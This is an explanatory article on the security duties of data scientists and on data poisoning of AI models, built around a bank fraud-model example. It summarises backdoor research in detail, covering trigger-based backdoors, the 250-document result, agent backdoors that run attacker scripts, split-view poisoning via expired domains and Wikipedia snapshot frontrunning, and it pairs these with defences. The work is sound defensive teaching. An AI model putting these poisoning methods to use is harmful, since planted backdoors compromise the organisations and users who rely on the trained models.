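# Security duties of data scientists when acquiring, exploring and preparing data for AI systems

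## What are the security duties of a data scientist?

A data scientist is anyone who selects, explores and prepares data and builds models from it, whatever their job title. A model here is software that learns its behaviour from examples. For instance, after processing millions of past card payments, it can sort new ones into legitimate and fraudulent. The security duties of a data scientist are the precautions that keep attackers from exploiting this work. Anyone who tampers with the examples can change what the model does. The examples are also often confidential, and opening a file or software package from outside can compromise the computer.

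Job titles are a poor guide to who has these duties. *Understanding AI job roles and career path*, part of the US General Services Administration's guide for federal agencies, describes a data scientist as someone who designs models and techniques, and a data engineer as someone who builds data science and AI tools for reliability, accuracy and scale. Neither description mentions obtaining the data. More often, "data engineer" means someone who builds and runs the systems that collect, move and transform data. Much of the difficulty in dividing security work arises at the handover between that person and the data scientist.

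### How data reaches a model

Data scientists start with data acquisition, obtaining data from within the organisation (internal data) or from elsewhere (external data). Internal data might be sales records or machine logs, while external data might come from a commercial supplier, a public download or a web crawl. In exploratory analysis, the data scientist then opens, summarises and plots the data to learn what it contains before building a model. Data preparation makes the data fit for training by cleaning, labelling, filtering, combining and splitting it. Labelling attaches the right answer to each example ("fraud" or "not fraud"). Splitting sets some examples aside as a test set, so that the team can measure the model on examples it was not trained on.

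During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the examples. Large language models go through this more than once. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, post-training shapes the result into a product, and fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset. The machines, storage, notebooks and software in which people handle data and build models make up the development environment. (A notebook is a document that mixes runnable code with its results. Much exploratory analysis happens in one.)

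In practice, the work doesn't always follow this order. A data scientist who sees something strange in a plot may go back for a fresh extract, and new data keeps arriving after the model goes into use. People also divide the process differently. *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (2020), a survey of 183 people with experience in data science teams, treats accessing and cleaning data as one stage out of six. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 paper from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), uses nine stages and groups collecting, cleaning and preparing data under "data engineering". These divisions matter because organisations tend to assign security duties by stage.

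The running example is a bank team that wants a model to flag fraudulent card payments. The team uses the bank's own transactions, which record the card number, merchant, amount and time, along with a label that investigators added later to mark confirmed fraud. It also uses a dataset, sold by a commercial supplier, that lists each merchant's trade, location and complaint history. The data scientist found the merchant dataset, downloaded a sample and looked at it in a notebook. A data engineer built the job that copies transactions out of the payments system every night. Together they join the two datasets on the merchant's identifier, drop broken rows, hold back the last two months for testing and train the model on the rest.

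### What there is to protect

The team must protect the model's behaviour, the confidentiality of the data, and the analyst's computer along with the credentials on it (passwords and access keys for other systems).

The main threat to the model's behaviour is data poisoning, which means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to alter what a model learns. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, part of an open AI security reference that more than 170 specialists maintain, distinguishes two kinds. Sabotage makes the model give bad results on regular inputs. Targeted poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a pattern or a circumstance. In an example from the Exchange that applies to the bank, poisoned data teaches a model to ignore one specific transaction amount,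 so the model passes a fraudulent transaction for that amount.

Sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor because it shows up in ordinary use. A model with a backdoor can perform well on every routine test. Reviewers can't find the backdoor by reading code or looking at the model's parameters, and testers mostly try normal cases. The test set may also be untrustworthy. OpenSSF describes an attacker who poisons a team's validation data so that a bad model passes. Backdoor researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wants. They also test how few poisoned records an attacker needs.

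According to the OWASP AI Exchange, attackers can poison data at the supplier, in transit, in storage or through ordinary use of the running system. At the bank, an employee of the merchant-data supplier could edit entries before the sale, or an intruder could change fraud labels in the bank's storage. A fraudster could also make a long run of payments that look harmless, knowing that the bank will collect them as training data. This requires no break-in, which is a reason not to treat internal data as safe by default.

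The most obvious threat to confidentiality is a leak from the development environment. Suppose the data scientist saves time by copying a year of transactions from the payments system, which has strict access rules, into a shared project folder with looser ones. Everyone with access to the folder can now read customers' spending. An attacker could exploit this, but a leak can just as well be accidental. Training or fine-tuning a model on an outside company's cloud also requires the team to send its documents there.

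Hostile code threatens the data scientist's computer and the credentials on it. OpenSSF describes a data scientist who installs a charting package from a compromised source to watch a model train. The package draws the charts but also sends the training data to somebody else. On the bank's machine, such a package could also look for access keys. With the right key, its author could read the transaction store or poison the model by rewriting the store's fraud labels.

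### Why ordinary software security falls short

Conventional software security developed around code. Developers review the code, scan it for known weaknesses and test it with invented records. The real customer data stays in the live system, which has the strongest defences. Data science disrupts this arrangement in a few ways.

Data scientists work with real, sensitive data in the development environment. A programmer can build a bank's payment page without seeing any customer's purchases, but a fraud-detection model learns little from invented data. Masking names and card numbers helps, but the spending patterns have to stay realistic. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that the guidance on separating development from live systems in ISO 27002, a widely used catalogue of security controls, only partly fits AI work, because the sensitive data is typically on the development side. The OWASP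 AI Exchange's *General controls* therefore recommends malware detection on engineers' machines, which hold training data worth stealing.

Changing the training data can also change how an AI system behaves. If someone alters a customer's record in an ordinary banking program, the program gives a wrong answer about that customer but its rules stay the same, whereas altered training records can change the rules a model applies to everybody. *AI Data Security* (2025) says that models learn their decision logic from data, so control over the data gives control over the logic. The US National Security Agency issued this guidance jointly with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

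An attacker may be able to damage a model without changing any records. In a scenario from OpenSSF, an attacker, often an insider, edits the configuration file that sets how much data a pipeline draws from each source, changing an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully curated source. A reviewer looking at the change would see only two numbers. The model gets worse, but standard validation may not detect the problem because the team had already checked and accepted every record.

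The tools data scientists use also pose security risks. Libraries for cleaning data and training models run inside the development environment, next to the sensitive data, and may never be part of the finished product. Standard application security testing can miss these risks, according to the OWASP AI Exchange. OpenSSF finds a similar gap in source code scanners, which may catch a dangerous command but do not take a training script's purpose into account and will not warn that it skips a necessary input check.

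The OWASP AI Exchange advises organisations to extend their existing security programme to AI rather than create a separate discipline, adding training data, test data, model parameters and experiment records to what they already protect. This seems right. Access control, encryption and logging still provide much of the protection needed, and the bank's existing rules would have prevented the leak from the shared folder if anyone had applied them to it. But the team cannot use those rules to determine whether a well-protected record is accurate. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners who do not distinguish machine-learning security from general IT security can overestimate what their established defences achieve.

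### Who does what

OpenSSF offers one of the more explicit divisions of labour. It assigns data engineering to a data engineer and a security engineer, and experimentation (choosing features and algorithms, training models and tuning them) to a data scientist and a security engineer. The security engineer is assigned to all nine stages. OpenSSF's data scientist wants tools with privacy and robustness built in, "without needing to become a security expert", and benefits from software that flags insecure data sources.

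This aim is sensible because few people are good at both jobs, and a safeguard that works by default protects careless people as well as careful ones. But the scheme depends on tools and colleagues that a data scientist may not have. The same paper describes its typical data engineer as often lacking built-in controls to validate a dataset's integrity, detect tampering or trace where data came from. It also lists data poisoning as a threat to data engineering but not to experimentation, although it recommends poisoned-data detection for both stages. A data scientist who read only the list of threats could reasonably conclude that poisoning was someone else's responsibility.

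In the bank's case, the checks in OpenSSF's scheme would come too late. The data scientist chose the merchant dataset and made the first copy before the data engineer had heard of it, and the data had been on a laptop with access to customer records before it reached the stage where the scheme puts the checks.

It is hard to say how often data scientists look for data themselves. For *Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (2025), researchers watched eight participants, recruited from data science professionals and graduate students, search for datasets of their choice with any tools they liked. This is decent evidence that people in these roles look for their own data, but hardly any evidence of how common it is in companies that employ data engineers.

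The NSA guidance handles the problem better because it bases the duty on what a person does with the data. It counts data scientists among "data consumers", technical staff who build or operate AI systems with data they did not produce or annotate. The consumer or the curator should verify a dataset, as far as possible, before ingesting it, and whoever acquires it must secure it from the moment of ingestion. On that reading, the bank's data scientist became responsible for the merchant sample on downloading it, regardless of the organisation chart.

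It is doubtful that data scientists are ready for these duties. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named, including poisoning. The paper attributes this to limited university teaching. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites the same research group's finding that functionality takes priority over security. Both papers rely on one older study, so awareness may have improved since. Even so, it would be unwise to design duties that only an expert could carry out. A workable list would have data scientists take a few specific actions at the right moments, and recognise when something looks odd enough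 to call a colleague.

Several of those actions involve keeping records. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Lineage is the part of provenance that links each dataset to the data behind it and to the models trained on it. Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation since a known point. Teams check integrity with a hash, a short value computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file does. A digital signature also proves which key holder approved the file. None of these can show that the data was accurate to begin with. The merchant file may arrive exactly as the supplier sent it and still contain poisoned entries. New data should therefore first go to a quarantine area, which is isolated storage and computing where people examine the data before it may join other data.

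Combining OpenSSF's roles with the NSA's rule that the acquirer is responsible gives a division like this:

| Stage | Main duty | Who acts | Who supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | Find out who made the data and how; get approval before copying it | Data scientist | Data engineer, security engineer |
| Making the first copy | Place it in the quarantine area; record its provenance and hash | Whoever obtains the data | Security engineer |
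| Exploratory analysis | Open it away from valuable credentials; report anything odd | Data scientist | Security engineer, subject expert |
| Preparation | Keep the original; log every change; limit access | Data engineer and data scientist | Data governance analyst |
| Training | Use only the approved version; record which data went into which model | Data scientist | Data engineer, security engineer |

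The data governance analyst in the table is a role from OpenSSF's scheme. The analyst checks that the use of data complies with privacy law and internal policy. Laws and contracts determine legal liability separately.

Even with a table of roles, each person may assume that someone else has done the checking. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* suggests drawing how data flows through the system, listing every dataset, model and tool along the way, and writing an owner or supplier beside each. This takes an afternoon or so. For the bank, the data scientist's name would go beside the merchant dataset, the data engineer's beside the nightly copy of transactions, and the security engineer's beside the quarantine area. In a small team, one person's name will be beside nearly everything. That person can combine the roles that carry out the work without much harm, but someone else should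 still approve new sources and changes to the training data, because a person working alone can alter a dataset, by accident or on purpose, without anybody noticing.

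## How does poisoned data change a model, and how little of it is enough?

A model learns from poisoned data the same way it learns from any other data. During training, software gives the model an example, compares the model's answer with the one recorded in the data, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the recorded answer more likely. It repeats this for thousands or billions of examples and never checks whether the recorded answers are true. When many examples share both a feature and an answer, the small adjustments add up, and the model comes to associate that feature with that answer.

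Suppose an intruder at the bank relabels all the confirmed frauds for one unusual amount as legitimate. Each altered record makes the model slightly more likely to treat that amount as a sign of a legitimate payment. The bank's millions of other records do little to correct this, because hardly any of them contain that amount. A small quantity of poisoned data may therefore change the model's behaviour even when the rest of a large dataset is sound.

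Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned. A virus scanner won't detect it because there is no malicious program to find.

### Sabotage, targeted errors and backdoors

An intruder could sabotage the bank's model by flipping fraud labels at random, which would make it worse at spotting every kind of fraud. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives label flipping as an example of an attack that degrades overall performance. A targeted error makes the model wrong about one subject, such as a particular merchant, but leaves it working normally on everything else. A backdoor gives the attacker more control, because anyone who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor by including the trigger in the input.

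In clean-label poisoning, every recorded label is correct. The attacker adds the trigger to examples that already have the desired label, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The fraudster who feeds the bank a long run of harmless payments could give them all the same odd feature. Investigators would correctly mark each payment as legitimate, so an audit of the labels against the case files would find nothing wrong. However, clean-label backdoors often need a higher proportion of poisoned data than backdoors that use false labels, according to *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025).

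In their own experiment, they fine-tuned chatbots on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, most of them ordinary. A few examples paired a harmful request containing the trigger with only a one-word agreement, so the answers themselves were neither false nor harmful. With more than about 50 such examples, the chatbots agreed almost every time the trigger appeared. The Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, often went on to supply the harmful answer, with an attack success rate of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after agreeing.

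A filter for harmful answers would have passed all of these examples. A filter for harmful requests would have flagged them, but it would also have flagged the legitimate safety examples in the same dataset, which paired harmful requests with refusals.

### Why a good test score proves little

Accuracy is an average over the test set, and a backdoor affects only the cases that contain the trigger. Say the bank holds back two million payments for testing and 40 of them happen to be for the attacker's chosen amount. If the model gets all 40 wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points. Retraining the model with a different random starting point could easily change the score by more than that.

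The test may miss even those 40 errors. If the intruder relabelled payments throughout the bank's storage, the held-back records contain the same false labels as the training records. When the model classifies a fraudulent payment as legitimate, the software counts the answer as correct because it matches the false label.

Researchers who study backdoors know the trigger, so they can test for it directly. Some also try near matches to see how precisely the model has learned the trigger. A bank that doesn't know the trigger can't run either test.

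### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. That made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and most attackers could not plant 0.1% of a huge collection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

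The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination, at random positions. They ran each of these 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

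The attack was meant to make each model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training, but it did not work with 100. The team tested no number in between, so the threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

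The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, of which 0.0035% were poisoned. The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, with little change in the attack's success. The models also learned the behaviour at similar points in training. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, models at the same percentage of their training had processed the same expected number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had processed far more text.

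The researchers then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also inserted the poison at three different points in training, the last of them almost at the end. Four batches of pure poison were enough each time, however much clean text had come before. (A batch is the group of examples that the software processes before each adjustment.)

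At 1,024 examples per batch, however, four batches amount to about 4,100 poisoned examples, roughly 16 times the 250 in the main result. The number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, but it depends on the target behaviour and on how the poisoned examples are arranged.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the German backdoor. The team compared one poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

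### Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset

Few organisations pre-train a language model, but many fine-tune one on a few thousand examples of their own. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

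They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The attack that made the model switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

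attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger n lowers the success rate, but only slightly. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. The researchers warn against using the formula to predict results for much larger datasets, because many other formulas would fit the same data.

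Training settings had a stronger effect than dataset size. The learning rate controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A team can't just choose the lowest rate, because the model also has to learn from the clean examples.

In one comparison of two fine-tuned models, a team choosing by benchmark score would have picked the one with a backdoor. The original Llama model got 95% right on an easy science quiz. It got 50% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 75% after fine-tuning on a dataset in which 100 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned. The researchers suspect that the poisoned model scored higher because its dataset was more varied. The comparison covered only one poisoned model and a quiz of 100 questions.

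### A backdoor that runs commands

Gibberish is easy to measure, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor in an agent, a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. Their agent wrote computer commands, and the attack succeeded when it wrote one that would download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time without changing the model again.

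The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained every model on poison-free data in three stages. The models first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised tasks with a reward for success (reinforcement learning).

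They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that would already exist on the target organisation's computers. With the file path, an employee's normal request can set off the backdoor, so the attacker has nothing more to do after poisoning the data.

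These are the average attack success rates after all the post-training, over three training runs for each combination:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
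| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 92.7%, is the share of requests for which the agent wrote the hostile command at least once in 32 runs. The researchers argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating whether an organisation would eventually suffer a break-in. For the risk on a single request, the appendix figure of 50.9% is more suitable, though it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs.

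The gap between the two measures also shows that the risk was uneven across requests. For the rare trigger at 4 billion parameters, a single attempt succeeded 1.8% of the time. If every request had carried that risk, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 44% of requests. The measured rate was 10.5%, so a small group of requests must have accounted for most of the successes. A tester who tried only a handful of requests, even many times each, could easily miss all the vulnerable ones.

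The largest model gained its backdoor from pre-training but rarely showed it until post-training on clean data began. With the ordinary trigger, a single attempt succeeded 3.8% of the time immediately after pre-training and 48.7% after the first post-training stage. Later stages barely changed the rate. According to the researchers, the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. An organisation that tested only the pre-trained model would have badly underestimated the danger.

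Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model. The fully trained poisoned models never wrote the hostile command in response to ordinary command-line requests without the trigger. Clean models never wrote it even when the trigger was present, so the poison almost certainly caused the behaviour.

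Documents that stated the association in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation transcripts of an agent at work, which reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger on the 32-attempt measure. This makes defence harder, because prose lacks the recognisable format that a filter could look for in transcripts.

### Does the number or the share matter?

For gibberish and language switching, the number of poisoned examples is clearly a better guide to whether an attack will succeed than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew. The main agent experiments can't separate them, because all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison.

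That amount was also much larger. In the study, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents of average length. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor. The rare trigger still worked on the largest model, but only for 1.4% of requests when each was attempted 32 times, and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor failed in all five runs.

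250 poisoned documents are therefore not enough for every model and every behaviour. Writing one exact command is harder for a model to learn than producing noise, and the agent backdoor also had to survive post-training before it was measured. Hu and colleagues could do only one run for each of these smaller amounts, and the results are erratic. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% on the larger one. The smaller model had less clean text, so its higher share of poison may explain the difference. Chance could also explain it, because at the full dose, three runs of the same experiment on the largest model gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

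*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data can matter in fine-tuning. The study trained models to answer one named person in German and everybody else normally. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500, adding more clean data weakened the effect once a typical batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect appeared at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples, and peaked at between 42% and 62% of responses. So clean data offered some protection near the threshold but very little above it. When the dataset stayed the same size, raising the poisoned share strengthened the effect up to a point and then weakened it.

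Some results that seem to show that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data could also be explained by the number of poisoned examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of models that reason in writing before they answer, reports that attack success rose from zero with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. In a dataset of fixed size, raising the share also raises the number, so this result fits either explanation.

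Sabotage may well work differently. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the clean examples for the same inputs, so the share of poisoned data should matter more. Researchers who study general damage tend to set the amount of poison as a share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, varies the percentage of poisoned tokens and measures the harm on clean text.

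### Does later training remove the poison?

Data scientists often retrain a model on fresh data, which sometimes removes the effect of earlier poisoning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. In pre-training, the German backdoor weakened more slowly. After one model had seen five poisoned batches, the backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and some of the effect remained when training ended.

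The researchers had better results with training that opposed the planted behaviour. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate substantially, and with at least 100 the rate was below 30%. Similar training brought the rate for Pythia's backdoor almost to zero. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a bank that suspects a backdoor without knowing what it does can't write examples to counteract it.

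Training on unrelated clean data has mostly failed to remove backdoors. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of it. In *Thought-Transfer*, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced attack success only from 81% to 80%, and in a separate test preference training reduced it from 60% to 56%. Microsoft also cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. These results are compatible with the successes above if clean training mainly corrects the behaviour it exercises. A backdoor would then stay mostly intact if its trigger never appeared in the new data.

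Clean training can even strengthen a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to train Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, to call a resource that the study terms an oracle. Early in reinforcement learning on harmless tasks, the model almost never made these calls, but the rate then rose sharply in all three runs. The model's task score rose at the same time, so the calls probably helped it earn rewards and the training reinforced them. In another experiment with a different planted behaviour, two models wrote more insecure code as harmless training went on.

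A backdoor that looks negligible today may therefore become significant, and a team that finds poisoned records in an old training set shouldn't assume that later updates have fixed the problem.

### From the laboratory to working systems

The largest model in these pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are orders of magnitude larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in their tests and did not level off. That extrapolation is reasonable, but it is based on only three models, all much smaller than frontier models. Developers of large models also often add a stage of training on high-quality text after pre-training, and none of these studies tested how that stage affects poisoning.

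The behaviours were also simple, in that the agent always wrote essentially the same command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pre-training data could teach a model to hide a different flaw in each program it writes, which would be harder to notice. Attackers may also find later training stages easier to target, because the datasets are smaller. In the Microsoft security article *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned post-training datasets and ready-made models can make coding agents run hostile code.

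All the attacks described here took place in experiments, and Souly and colleagues state that theirs was incomplete because they did not show that a backdoor would survive realistic post-training. It does seem possible for an attacker to get enough poison into a public collection. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common pre-training collection. That is more than the 0.1% in the agent experiments, although the poisoned text would still have to get past any filters the developer applies.

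The bank's fraud model classifies rows in a table and was not trained on web pages, so neither 250 documents nor 0.1% is a safety limit for it. The closest evidence comes from older research on classifiers. Tan and colleagues summarise that research as showing that tens of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor while accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed high. If the merchant-data supplier's file has two million entries and an employee there alters 300 of them, the poisoned share is 0.015%, so a rule that tolerated anything below 0.1% would let the file through. The bank would do better to ask how many records any one outsider could change unnoticed.

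## What should be checked before outside data is accepted?

Which check to use depends on who could have altered the data, and when. Checking a file's hash can reveal that someone swapped it after the publisher released it, but not that a page was already false when the publisher collected it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets and ready-made models fully, and they recommend combining several safeguards. A team can still learn a good deal about a source before accepting anything from it.

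| Source | Who can alter the data, and when | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners and anyone who can post on their pages, until the crawler arrives | Keep only material that several unconnected sites carry |
| List of links | Whoever controls each address, until the team downloads from it | Compare each file with a hash made when the publisher compiled the list |
| Snapshot of an editable site | Any editor, shortly before the snapshot | Use a snapshot that moderators have had time to correct |
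| Public dataset hub | The uploader, or an intruder in the uploader's account, at each new version | Confirm who the publisher is and stay on one version |
| Supplier or labelling contractor | Staff, subcontractors and intruders, until delivery | Question the supplier; test its work on records with known answers |
| Another model | Whoever trained or instructed the model, before it wrote the data | Find out which model it was and what instructions it had |

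### Web crawls

A web crawl automatically gathers pages from sites whose owners have usually never heard of the team. The NSA guidance rates crawls as riskier than other large web datasets because no trusted curator checks for malicious edits and nobody holds an original version to compare a page with. A large change to a page isn't suspicious in itself, since honest owners often rewrite their pages.

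The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sites. For example, a developer could keep an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning harder because an attacker would have to alter many sites, but one person can run a lot of websites, and honest sites copy from each other. The rule also discards accurate information that appears on only one site. The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to vet crawled data avoid using it until there is a better way to establish trust, and most small teams should follow that advice.

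Some people poison their own material because they object to scraping. Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, lets artists slightly alter images so that a model trained on enough of them learns the wrong association for a word. Some site owners run software that feeds crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense. Better passwords won't prevent any of this, because it doesn't involve a break-in. A crawler that obeys a site's instructions should avoid many of these traps, because their operators mostly target crawlers that don't.

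### Links whose content changes

Most early poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get poisoned data into a dataset. They found that the content at a link can change after a dataset's publisher lists the link, and that an attacker can time an edit so that a snapshot includes it.

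Publishers often release large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and sharing them could breach copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. In the meantime, the owner of an address can replace the image. If the owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and do the same. This is called split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

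At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% in some of the newest datasets to at least 0.61% in FaceScrub, a 2014 dataset of celebrity faces. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

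To test whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images on domains that an attacker could have bought for a combined $1,000, and left the captions unchanged because a real attacker couldn't edit them. The attack made the trained model misclassify a targeted image 60% of the time. In a separate test, the attack made the model classify a chosen image as not safe for work more than 90% of the time.

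They also bought several expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests for missing images, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anybody had tried this. In a search of two datasets, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. They collected most of this evidence in 2022, so it is mildly reassuring about that year but doesn't rule out later attacks.

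Hashes solve the problem if the publisher makes them when it first collects the images and the user checks them at download. Since the researchers reported the weakness, four LAION datasets and two Conceptual Captions datasets have gained hashes of their image contents. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no such hashes when the researchers updated the paper.

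A strict hash check can also discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one Conceptual Captions dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably resized or re-encoded most of the others. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. A team that can't accept losing so much data should look for a dataset that comes as complete files.

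### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes complete copies for them instead. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do so preserves it. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying followed a published schedule and a regular order, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. An attacker could use that prediction to make a malicious edit just before the copy, which the researchers call frontrunning.

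The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia that Souly and colleagues cite comes from this paper, which used 18 months of editing records for the English edition. The estimate ignores Wikipedia's blocks on abusive accounts and limits on rapid editing, which make poisoning that many articles unrealistic. An attack on a few chosen articles is more plausible, especially if the attacker repeats an edit after volunteers remove it. Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and estimates across the 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

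The best remedy is to give editors more time to correct a snapshot. The researchers calculated that allowing a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Copying articles in random order would also help. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. But in May 2025 the NSA still described the snapshot times as known and recommended both remedies, so the problem may remain.

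The NSA tells users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. If there is no such party, a team can take an older snapshot, compare the articles it needs with those in a later snapshot, and review any passage that editors have since removed. This won't catch an edit too subtle for editors to notice.

### Public dataset hubs

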